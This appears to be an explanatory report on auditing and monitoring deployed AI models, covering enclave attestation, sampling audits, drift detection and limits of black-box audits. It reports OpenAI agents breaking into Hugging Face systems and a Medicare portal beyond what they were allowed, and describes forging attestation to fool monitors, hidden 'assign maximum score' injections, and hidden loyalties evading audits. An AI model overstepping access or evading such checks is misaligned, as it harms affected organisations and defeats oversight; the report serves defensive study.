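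They tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in an Amazon enclave without a GPU. To save memory, they compressed each weight to four bits. They sent 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. It wrote toxic replies in 2.4% of cases, against 2.6% for the uncompressed model.

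The enclave generated 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on the GPU, so a 500-token reply would take about four and a half minutes. The paper reports that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but its own prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens give a ratio of 48. The lower figure matches the ratio for an ordinary CPU without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU, and the losses of a few per cent on Blackwell GPUs suggest that a current system would do far better.

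The prototype requires everyone to trust Amazon, which makes the enclave's hardware. Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that block the service, and they leave replay protection to later versions. A user can prove what one reply was, but an auditor can't tell how many others there were because the protocol doesn't number them.

The same approach could cover decisions made by public bodies. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers an agency that uses a language model to score research proposals. The agency wants to keep the scoring rules secret so that applicants can't write for the model, while a rejected applicant wants proof that the agency followed its own rules. An independent board could check a signed bundle for each proposal. The bundle contains:

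- hashes of the file the applicant submitted and of a cleaned version without hidden text
- a hash of the full input to the model and the measurement of the model and scoring rules
- the model's scores and comments, with their hash
- a timestamp from an outside authority

The agency publishes a signed list of approved hashes in advance, so it can't later change which model and rules count as correct. Each bundle goes into a log that reveals any later deletion.

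This design has no prototype or measurements, and it has two weak points. First, software outside the enclave removes hidden instructions, such as "assign maximum score", before the model reads the proposal. An auditor would have to repeat this cleaning on the original file to confirm that the software removed nothing else. Second, the bundles have no sequence numbers. A language model that samples its replies can give the same proposal different scores, so a dishonest official could run it ten times and log only the result they wanted. Numbering each evaluation before it starts would expose the nine unlogged runs.

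A valid bundle shows which model and rules produced the scores, but Bicakci says explicitly that it doesn't show the scores were fair. Knowing the exact model also doesn't explain why it reached a particular score.

### Checking a random sample

An auditor can also test whether a recorded reply could have come from the model the provider claims to run. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for ordinary servers, mainly to catch companies that charge for a large model and secretly run a cheaper one.

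For each token, the server records the probabilities it used and sends the user a hash of them along with the reply. The auditor poses as an ordinary user and reveals who they are only after receiving a reply. The server must then run the claimed model again in high precision on the same tokens and prove how far the recorded probabilities are from the new ones. The hash prevents the server from changing its records after it learns that the request was a test.

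Rounding always causes small gaps between the two sets of probabilities, so the test counts only large ones. With Llama 3 70B, the gap exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps when the server ran the model as promised, with 16-bit numbers. This rose to 1.7% when the server used 8-bit numbers, and to 11% when it substituted a model with 8 billion weights. When applied to single replies, the test caught 42–99% of those from a substituted model, but only 1.3–10.3% of those from the 8-bit version.

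Even a weak test works if the auditor repeats it often enough. Suppose the server cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of those. The chance of at least one detection in 3,000 checks is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1 \times 0.01)^{3000} \approx 95\%$$

The method slowed the servers by 0.3–1.0%. Producing a proof takes 400 to 900 times as much computation as producing the original reply, but few requests need one. The records take up about 1 kilobyte per token, or 86 gigabytes a day for the example language model, and the server can delete them after the deadline for checking.

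In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the proof came from a program in an Intel TDX enclave, although they present the method as needing no trusted hardware. Their prototype therefore still relies on a CPU enclave, though it doesn't need a GPU enclave. The alternative, a purely mathematical proof, is still far too slow for large models.

The rate of false alarms is also uncertain. Guo and colleagues put it below 1 in 100,000 requests by fitting a statistical curve to the largest gaps, but they tested only a few thousand honest requests. None of those raised an alarm, which by the rule of three supports only a rate below roughly 1 in 1,000. Their auditor makes 3,000 checks a day and rejects a server after four alarms, so if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, an honest server would fail on about 35% of days.

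The method assumes a server that cheats for profit, does so on at least 10% of requests and can't recognise the auditor. These assumptions fit a company trying to save money, but not someone who wants to alter a few important replies. If a server changed 1 reply in 10,000 and the test caught 40% of the changed ones, 3,000 checks would have only an 11% chance of finding one. For rare changes, a signed record of every reply is much better evidence than a sample.

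### Attacks on the hardware

All these signatures depend on keys inside the processor. Three attacks published in 2025, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, use a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. All three require physical access to the machine.

SecurityWeek reports that WireTap and Battering RAM worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works with DDR5, which current servers use, so it affects Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the technologies behind most enclaves for language models. According to a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the researchers extracted secret attestation keys from some fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. They also used such keys to get around NVIDIA's protection, so that an AI model could run outside an enclave while appearing to be in one.

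Anyone who steals an attestation key can sign a statement that the approved model and monitor are running, then create a new key pair and sign a complete, correctly linked chain of invented records. A verifier couldn't tell these records from real ones. KU Leuven (2025), the university where Battering RAM was developed, adds that the attack leaves no trace and that a software update can't easily remove the weakness because it is in the hardware's design.

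The manufacturers don't plan to fix this. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are outside what its enclaves are meant to resist. AMD takes the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announces no countermeasures. It had given the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to a physical attack reported by researchers at KU Leuven and other universities.

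How much this matters depends on who has physical access to the machine. The bank rents its server, so it would need help from someone in the cloud company's data centre to forge records. An AI developer with its own data centre has that access and possibly a motive. Under a treaty, the inspected country might have years of access and the use of a national laboratory. Gloria Z therefore counts physical attacks as a central threat in that setting, along with a manufacturer secretly certifying false keys for its own government.

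Attackers don't always need physical access. Tom's Hardware describes a 2026 attack on AMD processors, called Fabricked, that uses only software to let a malicious host read and change an enclave's memory and forge its attestation. The researchers reported that it worked every time. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* appears to describe the same flaw, and lists firmware updates for the affected processors.

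A firmware update helps only if the verifier requires it. WhatsApp's original software read the firmware version from the attestation report, where compromised old firmware could have reported a newer version. Meta now takes the version from a certificate signed by AMD. Trail of Bits also found that users' devices would have accepted an attestation from any suitable AMD processor, including one in an attacker's possession. If devices accept attestations only from machines on a published list, an attacker has to gain access to one of those machines.

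An auditor can also require matching results from enclaves made by two manufacturers, so that a forger has to break both. However, Schnabl and colleagues point out that the weights and prompts must then be inside both enclaves, so breaking either one is enough to expose them.

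## How quickly problems show, and what an alert is worth

Staff can learn of a problem too late to help, even when the records are genuine and complete. Suppose a software update at midnight makes the bank's loan model too generous. Each record leaves the enclave within a second, but a statistical test needs almost three hours of decisions to distinguish the change from chance. Nobody sees the alert until the staff arrive at nine, by which time the model has made 3,750 decisions.

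People often call a monitor "real-time" because its reports arrive within seconds. It is more useful to compare the total delay, $D$, with the time in which harm occurs. The delay has four parts:

$$D = d_{\text{collect}} + d_{\text{export}} + d_{\text{detect}} + d_{\text{respond}}$$

The monitor has to collect the record and get it out of the enclave, then a test has to detect the problem, and a person has to respond to the alert. The monitor works in real time for a particular kind of harm if $D$ is shorter than the time between the model's decision and the harm. If the bank pays out loans two days after approving them, a nine-hour delay is short enough to stop every faulty loan. If it pays within a minute, the same monitor is too late for almost all of them.

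Splitting the delay also helps the bank decide where to save time. Here, speeding up collection and export would save at most about a second, while having someone on duty at night would save six hours. If the egress policy released only hourly totals, export alone could take up to an hour.

### Two incidents at OpenAI

Two 2026 incidents involving OpenAI give an idea of how long detection and response can take, though neither is a case of enclave monitoring.

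Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Its staff traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began and a week after it ended.

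An earlier warning came on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. The staff on call investigated and advised that the test the agents were running didn't need to stop. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, but that target doesn't include the time it takes to detect it.

The other incident took much longer to discover. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the breach about eight weeks later, in mid-August, while reviewing older activity because of the July attack. The mid-August date is from OpenAI's own account, cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September,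 84 days after the access. The government's own systems hadn't detected it either, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Bot Mutiny also describes the delays that followed. OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, and the agency passed it to Australia's cyber security authority on 15 September.

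### Testing for a change

The loan model's inputs and outputs are available as soon as it makes a decision, so the quickest tests look for a change in those. Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI), which compares two distributions. The bank divides applicants into groups, for example by income. If $q_j$ is the share of applicants in group $j$ during a reference period and $P_j$ is the share now, then

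$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (P_j - q_j) \ln\left(\frac{P_j}{q_j}\right)$$

The index is zero if the shares are identical and grows as the difference between them increases. According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), by the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. If a group is empty in one period but not in the other, the index is infinite, so the bank has to choose its groups carefully.

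The same formula works for the model's decisions. Suppose the bank has tightened its lending and now normally approves 40% of applicants, and a fault raises this to 44%. The PSI is

$$0.04 \ln\frac{0.44}{0.40} - 0.04 \ln\frac{0.56}{0.60} \approx 0.007$$

This is far below 0.1, even though the bank is approving 400 extra loans a day. By the rule of thumb, the bank wouldn't notice a problem until approvals reached about 56%, however many decisions it examined.

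With small samples, the PSI can raise false alarms. Chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly $(k-1)/n$ for $k$ groups and $n$ records, if the reference sample is large. With ten groups and 50 records, that is already 0.18. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard dataset of personal incomes, with no change in the data and an alarm threshold of 0.2. With 50 records a day, the PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records it did so on 12.2 days on average, with 200 on 1.6, and with 300 on none.

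The bank has plenty of records overall but only about 200 a day for each of its 50 branches. If every branch behaved like Singh's simulation, the bank would get about 80 false alarms a month. It could avoid most of them by testing each branch once a week, but it would then take longer to detect problems.

To detect the rise from 40% to 44%, the bank needs a test that takes the number of decisions into account. Let $p_0$ be the normal approval rate and $p_1$ the new one. If the bank accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the change, it needs about

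$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

decisions. For 40% and 44% this gives about 1,200, which the model makes in just under three hours. A rise to only 42% would take about 4,700 decisions, or 11 hours, because halving the change roughly quadruples the number needed.

The 5% applies to each test, and the bank would run the test about eight times a day, so it could expect a false alarm every two or three days from the approval rate alone. Testing 20 input features the same way would add about eight false alarms a day.

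A sequential test avoids fixed batches by updating a running total after every decision. In the CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum, let $x_t$ be 1 if decision $t$ is an approval and 0 if it isn't. Starting from $S_0 = 0$, the monitor calculates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. A sensible value for $k$ is 0.42, halfway between the normal rate and the one the bank wants to detect. Each approval then adds 0.58 and each refusal subtracts 0.42. At the normal rate the total tends to fall by 0.02 per decision, so it keeps returning to zero. At 44% it tends to rise by 0.02 per decision.

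With $h = 40$, the test would raise one false alarm every three to four weeks, according to a standard approximation. It would take about 1,700 decisions, or four hours, to detect the rise to 44%. This is slightly slower than the three-hour batch, but the test would raise far fewer false alarms. A jump to 60% would trigger an alarm in about half an hour. The bank would need a second total to detect a fall in approvals.

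CUSUM suits an enclave because the monitor needs to store only one number. The monitor can run the test inside the enclave and export only the alarm, so the bank doesn't have to wait for the next hourly total. Researchers already use CUSUM charts to monitor medical AI, as *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes in its review of earlier work.

Neither test can explain why approvals rose. An advertising campaign might have attracted wealthier applicants, in which case the model is probably working correctly. If the applicants look the same as before, the bank should check whether someone has changed the threshold or the model version, both of which are in the monitor's records.

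The same methods work for the language model, which sends two replies a second. Suppose a classifier normally flags 1% of replies and the share rises to 1.5%. By the formula above, the developer could detect this after about 3,500 replies, which takes about half an hour.

### Waiting for the outcome

A model can keep its approval rate steady and still approve the wrong people. To find out, the bank has to wait and see who repays. If the first payment is due after a month and the bank counts a loan as in default after another 90 days, the earliest defaults appear after four months. The model will have made 1.2 million decisions by then. The bank never learns whether the applicants the model declined would have repaid.

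It would therefore be useful if a change in the inputs could predict a loss of accuracy. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, examined whether it could for four AI models in use at a large healthcare organisation. He followed each model for 18 to 24 months, covering about 1.8 million predictions in total. Nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds in that time.

Kopanitsa measured two aspects of accuracy. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Calibration is whether the predicted risks match what happens. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20% of them have the outcome. The calibration slope is 1 for a well-calibrated model and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme.

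The table compares the models before launch with the period after their first six months in use. The last two columns show how strongly the slope was associated with missing inputs and with a change in the patients' demographics. Zero means no association, and a negative number means calibration was worse when more inputs were missing or the demographics had changed more.

| What the model predicts | Wait for the outcome | AUROC | Calibration slope | Missing inputs | Demographics |
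|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 1–3 days | 0.82 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 | −0.42 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 | −0.38 | −0.04 |
| Diagnosis in outpatients | 2–8 weeks | 0.84 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 | −0.24 | −0.03 |
| Poor outcome after a scan | 7–30 days | 0.86 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

Missing inputs were clearly associated with worse calibration in all four models, and late data in three, while demographic change had almost no association. Measures of how data reached the model explained an extra 21–28% of the variation in calibration, compared with 5–7% for measures of the patient population. Problems with data delivery also tended to appear before or alongside the loss of calibration, while the outcomes needed to confirm that loss arrived days or weeks later.

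A monitor inside the enclave could count missing inputs and measure the age of each value without exporting personal data. The bank might have a similar problem if a credit agency started sending its reports late and the software filled in averages instead.

This is only one study, by one author at one organisation. Missing data and poor calibration both increased gradually over the same months, so something else might have caused both. The figures are monthly, so each model provides at most 24 data points. The result is a good reason to track missing data, but a bank can't use it to calculate how much accuracy it has lost.

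Credit models can also lose calibration while still ranking applicants well. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) tested three models on loans made after those used in training. Their AUROC, which measures ranking, didn't fall, but their Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome) worsened by almost 0.05. If a recession doubled everyone's risk of default, a model could still rank applicants perfectly, but a bank with a fixed threshold could approve far too many of them.

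Input tests can raise an alarm when little is wrong. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, monitors the inputs of a model that predicts which patients will need hospital care, and it detected a real shift in the results of one laboratory test. But *A global log for medical AI* (2025) implies that the shift had little effect on the predictions, because the test was only one of 48 inputs and not an important one. *CredWise* (2026) found that the PSI for borrowers' use of their credit limits rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018, a substantial shift by the rule of thumb, but states that this doesn't prove the credit model had become worse.

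The tests can also miss a serious failure. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) changed the relationship between the inputs and the outcome but left the inputs alone. The model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were correct) fell substantially, while two standard tests on the altered part of the data stayed below their alarm levels. A few alarms on other inputs appeared even before the change. The bank would face a similar change if an employer collapsed and its workers became much less likely to repay, while their declared incomes stayed the same.

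*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results with records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The study simulated the use of a model that predicts deaths in hospital and tested for changes in its output without using the outcomes. The method detected a change in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. It detected nothing when two hospitals upgraded a third test. It also found no overall change during the COVID-19 pandemic, but a 14-day moving window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. The length of the window can therefore determine whether monitoring detects a short crisis.

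The bank can shorten the wait by counting missed first payments, which appear after one month instead of four. It can also ask loan officers to decide a random sample of applications without showing them the model's answer. This takes a day or two, but it measures whether the model agrees with the officers, who may be wrong.

### What a single alert is worth

The tests above look for changes across thousands of decisions. A monitor can also flag individual decisions that look harmful, but most of its alerts will be false if harm is rare.

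Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the bank's decisions is harmful, for example because the model approved a forged application. The monitor catches 90% of harmful decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On an average day, one of the 10,000 decisions is harmful and 9,999 are not, so the monitor produces 0.9 true alerts and about 100 false ones. The chance that a particular alert is true is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.9\%$$

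or about 1 in 112. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the staff spend almost 17 hours a day to find roughly one harmful decision. They may start to ignore the alerts or switch them off, which Singh describes as alarm fatigue.

Catching more of the harmful decisions would barely help, because even a monitor that caught all of them would give one true alert for every 100 false ones. For half of the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. By the rule of three, to show that a monitor is this accurate, the bank would have to test it on about 33,000 harmless decisions without a single false alarm.

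A second check is more practical. If another classifier with the same error rates examined only the flagged decisions, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 0.8 true alerts and one false alert a day would remain. But the two classifiers would probably make some of the same mistakes, since both may flag an unusual but honest application. A check that uses different evidence, such as a call to the applicant's employer, is more likely to be independent.

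Even a monitor with many false alarms can detect a widespread fault quickly. Suppose an update makes 1 decision in 100 harmful. The monitor would then produce 90 true alerts and 99 false ones a day, 189 in all, compared with the usual 101. Chance would normally change the daily total by only about 10, so the increase would stand out. Almost half the alerts would be true, a much higher share than usual. The bank should therefore track the number of alerts as well as check each one.

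### Should the monitor be able to stop a decision?

A passive monitor can't wrongly block anyone. If the bank turned the same monitor into a filter, the filter would refuse about 100 legitimate applicants a day to stop 0.9 harmful decisions. It might also refuse some groups more often than others, such as self-employed people if the classifier flagged their income as unusual.

The bank tested its loan model for accuracy and fairness before using it. A passive monitor leaves the model unchanged, so those test results still apply. If the bank added a filter instead, it would have to test the model and filter together, and a fault in the filter could stop all lending.

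However, a passive monitor can't prevent the first harm, because even with a perfect classifier it can only report a harmful decision after the model has made it. This limitation is less serious if the bank can still reverse the decision.

An alert about a loan under review can usually prevent harm. If the bank waits two days before paying out, its staff have time to check every alert and cancel a forged application before any money leaves. False alarms take up staff time, but no legitimate applicant loses a loan because of them. Blocking the decision automatically would add very little protection. Wrongful refusals are harder to put right, because an applicant may have lost a house by the time the bank calls back, so staff should check alerts about refusals first.

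A sent payment is different because the bank may never recover the money once it reaches a criminal's account. Suppose the bank uses a similar model to approve 10,000 instant payments a day, with the same rate of harm and the same monitor. An alert one second after the money arrives is too late. Automatic holds could prevent most of these losses, but would also delay about 100 legitimate payments a day.

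The bank can compare the two costs. Let $L$ be the loss from a harmful payment and $C$ the cost of wrongly holding an honest one. Holding every flagged payment is worthwhile if

$$0.9L > 100C$$

so the loss has to be at least 111 times the cost of a wrongful hold. If a hold costs $20 in staff time and inconvenience, it is worthwhile when the average harmful payment is more than about $2,200. For smaller payments, the bank would do better to accept the occasional loss and use the alerts to improve its checks.

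A fixed waiting period lets the bank keep the monitor passive and still prevent some of these losses. The bank could hold every large payment to a new recipient for 30 minutes, whether or not the monitor flags it, and let staff cancel a payment during that time. The model's outputs would stay the same, and a person would make the final decision. But every customer making such a payment would wait, and the bank would need someone on duty day and night to handle an alert about every 14 minutes.

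Before the model goes into use, the parties can agree on how to respond to faults that affect many decisions. *High Time for Pathology AI*, which concerns models that examine tissue samples, recommends separate warning and stop thresholds and a plan for returning to an earlier version. Staff investigate after a warning and can temporarily suspend the model if safety is threatened. The bank could likewise treat a CUSUM total of 40 as a warning and a higher value as a reason to send all applications to loan officers. It would need enough officers to take over, or 10,000 people a day would be left waiting for an answer.

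## What cannot be learned when the model's reasoning is hidden

The monitor can show that the bank's model has started approving more people, or flag a decision that looks wrong, but it may not be able to show the model's reasons. Those reasons matter because they often determine how the model will treat the next unusual applicant.

A gateway can record only what enters the model and what comes out. A monitor inside the inference software may have the same limit if the model owner refuses to export internal values.

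### The argument

The case against learning a model's reasons from such records has three premises:

1. The monitor records only the model's inputs and outputs.
2. Two different internal procedures can produce the same output for every input recorded so far.
3. Those procedures can produce different outputs for an input that hasn't arrived yet.

If all three are true, the records can't show which procedure is running or how the model will treat the new input.

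One hypothetical loan model approves anyone who earns at least $40,000. Another approves anyone with a postcode in the north of the city, regardless of income. So far, every applicant from the north has earned more than $40,000 and every applicant from the south has earned less.

| Applicant | Income | Postcode | Income model | Postcode model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $62,000 | North | Approve | Approve |
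| 2 | $31,000 | South | Decline | Decline |
| 3 | $48,000 | North | Approve | Approve |
| 4 | $27,000 | South | Decline | Decline |
| 5 | $55,000 | South | Approve | Decline |

The models first disagree on Applicant 5, who has just moved to a new housing estate in the south. Before she applied, a million records like the first four would have been no more useful than four for telling the models apart. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability, which means that two explanations predict exactly the same data, so more of the same data can't separate them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models, two of which can behave identically throughout a test and differently outside it.

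Features in real data are rarely this closely correlated. If 2% of the bank's applicants were high earners in the south or low earners in the north, 200 decisions a day would help tell the two models apart. So the argument is strongest when two explanations agree almost perfectly. But an analyst also has to think of the postcode explanation before checking it, and a model with 20 features allows a huge number of other explanations.

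Someone may have to make a decision even when the records don't settle the matter. Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, calculate how often that person must be wrong. Suppose a safe update and a harmful update to a system leave identical records. A reviewer approves an update with probability $p$, rejects it with probability $q$ and declines to decide with probability $r$. Because the records are identical, these probabilities are the same for both updates. Approval is wrong for the harmful update and rejection is wrong for the safe one. Since $p + q = 1 - r$,

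$$\max(p, q) \ge \frac{1-r}{2}$$

A reviewer who declines to decide 20% of the time will be wrong at least 40% of the time on one of the two updates.

Behera and Payal also built 272 pairs of simulated updates with identical records and opposite consequences. Each of nine decision rules gave the same verdict on both updates in every pair. This confirms the reasoning, but the records were identical by design, so the experiment doesn't show how often such pairs occur in practice.

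### Richer outputs

A monitor can often record more than the final decision, such as the model's score. Suppose the income model gives higher scores to higher earners, while the postcode model gives 0.80 to everyone in the north. Applicants 1 and 3 would then get different scores from the income model but the same score from the postcode model. A monitor that recorded scores could tell the models apart before applicant 5 arrived.

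Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that adding a monitor to any set of monitors helps only if it separates two cases that look the same on every monitor already in the set. A second copy of the decision log therefore adds nothing, however long it is, but a log of scores may add a lot.

For a language model, the closest equivalent is the full set of token probabilities. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves that even these can't always show where a preference comes from, because the software around a model can change the probabilities before drawing a token. Suppose a model is equally likely to recommend brand A or brand B. A hidden rule adds 0.34 to A's score and subtracts 0.51 from B's, which changes the probabilities to 70% and 30%. A model that learned to prefer A during training could produce the same probabilities without a hidden rule.

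The same trick works for almost any preference. To change a token's probability from $p_i$ to $q_i$, the rule adds $\ln(q_i/p_i)$ to its score. The only restriction is that the rule can't introduce a token to which the model gives zero probability. Camargo says a provider could do this, but doesn't claim that any provider does.

Timing can rule out some explanations. If replies take two seconds longer whenever a prompt mentions a product, the system may be searching a database. But a busy server also delays replies, and adding a number to a score takes so little time that timing probably wouldn't reveal it. An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can compare the copy's output probabilities with those of the live service. A difference would show that something had changed, but not whether the cause was the weights, a hidden instruction or a rule applied afterwards.

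### Planned tests and attestation

An auditor can learn more by choosing the inputs. To find out whether the bank's model uses postcodes, the auditor can submit the same application twice, changing only the postcode. If the decision changes, the auditor knows that the model uses the postcode without having looked inside it. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (2026), a paper on testing how language models reason, cites earlier studies in which deliberately changing the inputs revealed failures that accuracy figures had hidden.

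A passive monitor can't send these pairs, so it has to wait for real applicants who happen to differ in the right way. The bank or the regulator can run the test separately, preferably on a copy of the model in another enclave so that the test doesn't issue a real loan to an invented applicant.

An auditor can test a small model on every possible input. If the input is twenty yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and a model that makes 10,000 decisions a second could work through them in under two minutes. The auditor would then know every decision the model can make, without needing to know how it makes them. This is impossible for a language model. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of possible 100-token prompts has 511 digits.

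Tests on a copy are useful only if the live model is the same, which attestation and a hash of the weights can together establish. If a complete test showed that changing the postcode never changed a decision, the regulator can apply that result to the model that handles real applicants. But the hash provides no evidence about the effect of postcodes if nobody varied them in testing.

Attestation also helps auditors find hidden rules. If the measurement covers the sampling software and its settings, an auditor can search the code for anything that favours brand A. But if the preference is in the weights, the hash identifies the model but can't be used to find out why its outputs favour A.

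### Models that match in testing and differ in use

The best-known evidence on real models comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on ordinary test data. These models may still rely on different patterns, and which one training produces can depend on something as arbitrary as a random seed.

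In one experiment, researchers trained 15 versions of a model to predict acute kidney injury from the hospital records of 703,782 patients in the United States. They used three network designs with five random seeds each. On a standard measure of accuracy, all 15 scored between 34.59 and 36.61. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. The timing and the removed tests reflect hospital routine more than the state of a patient's kidneys. After these changes, the scores fell and spread further apart. Two versions that differed only in their seed each reversed many decisions, but mostly different ones.

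They found a similar pattern in 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, which they trained to judge how similar two sentences are. All the versions' ratings correlated closely with people's ratings (0.87 to 0.90), but the versions varied widely in how much they relied on gender. The correlation between a version's gender associations for different jobs and the share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

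These results support a weaker claim than the second premise. Two models with the same average accuracy can disagree about individual patients, and running both on the same records would reveal this. But a bank usually runs only one model, so it can't make this comparison. Good results on familiar cases are then weak evidence of which patterns the model relies on.

A model can predict correctly using a rule that would be dangerous to act on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A monitor that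 compared predictions with outcomes would have found nothing wrong, but the model would have caused harm once a hospital used it to send these patients home.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset. Logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, had an AUROC of 0.77. The networks had presumably learned the asthma rule too. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't find out what else might need correcting.

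Caruana and colleagues later used data on 14,199 patients to train a model whose terms people can read individually. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.86 against 0.84). It had also learned the asthma rule, but now anyone could see the rule and remove it. The model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, possibly for the same reason. A bank whose model uses a few dozen features could consider this type of model, which would show much of what a monitor can't.

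### What fresh outcomes can settle

Behera and Payal tested whether outcomes collected after an update can separate the safe and harmful cases that looked identical beforehand. Their method estimates the rate of harm in each group of people. It approves an update only if the rate is clearly below a limit in every group, rejects it if the rate is clearly above the limit in any group, and otherwise reports that it can't tell. After $n$ outcomes from one of $G$ groups, the margin of error on each side of the observed rate is

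$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(2Gn(n+1)/\alpha\right)}{2n}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of an error. The margin is wider than in an ordinary survey because it remains valid however often someone checks the results.

With up to 20,000 simulated outcomes per update, the method classified all 272 safe and 272 harmful updates correctly in at least 16 of 20 repeated runs. In a harder series that varied the size of the effect, the size of the affected group and the share of missing outcomes, it reached the required reliability within 20,000 outcomes for only four of 18 combinations.

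Under the formula, with two groups and $\alpha = 5\%$, the bank needs about 4,200 outcomes for a margin of five percentage points. If one group makes up 2% of applicants, that takes 210,000 applications, or three weeks' worth, and the bank then has to wait four months for the earliest defaults. The method also assumes that missing outcomes are unrelated to harm. That isn't true for a lender, because the applicants it declined never get the chance to repay.

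### Audits without internal access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compares what auditors can learn from different kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors choose inputs and see the outputs. White-box access also lets them see the weights and activations and retrain the model, which can reveal hidden abilities. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, training data and the developer's test results.

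The main objection to black-box audits is that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't prove that there are none without further assumptions. The results also depend heavily on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. A developer who knows the test can fix the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw.

In the pneumonia project, people can see from a readable model that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but they also need to know how hospitals treated asthma patients to understand why that rule is dangerous.

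*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that black-box audits missed a hidden behaviour trained into a model unless the auditors knew what to look for.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and argues that the results faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is too optimistic for models that can recognise a test, but the proposed minimum is reasonable. A passive monitor can't choose inputs, so it falls short of that minimum and can add to black-box audits but not replace them.

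### Five blind spots

Depending on what the monitor is missing, more records of the same kind are sometimes enough. In other cases the bank needs different data, such as results from planned tests, outcomes or logs from another system, or it needs access to the model's weights, activations or reasoning text.

A model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose loan officers have always phoned applicants with a missed payment on file and arranged automatic repayments. These borrowers repay unusually well, so the model learns that a missed payment lowers the risk. Its predictions are accurate until the bank stops the calls. More records won't reveal the problem while the calls continue, but the bank can find it by submitting the same application with and without the missed payment and seeing that the score is higher with it. Internal access could also reveal similar rules that nobody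 thought to test.

Some behaviour appears only under a rare condition. For example, if the training data used an income of $99,999 as a placeholder for the bank's own staff, who were always approved, the model may now approve anyone who enters that figure. By the rule of three, the bank's monitor needs about 3,000 decisions, or just over seven hours, for a 95% chance of recording a condition that occurs in 1 in 1,000 cases. A one-in-a-million condition would take 300 days, and the bank would still have to notice one odd approval among millions of ordinary ones.

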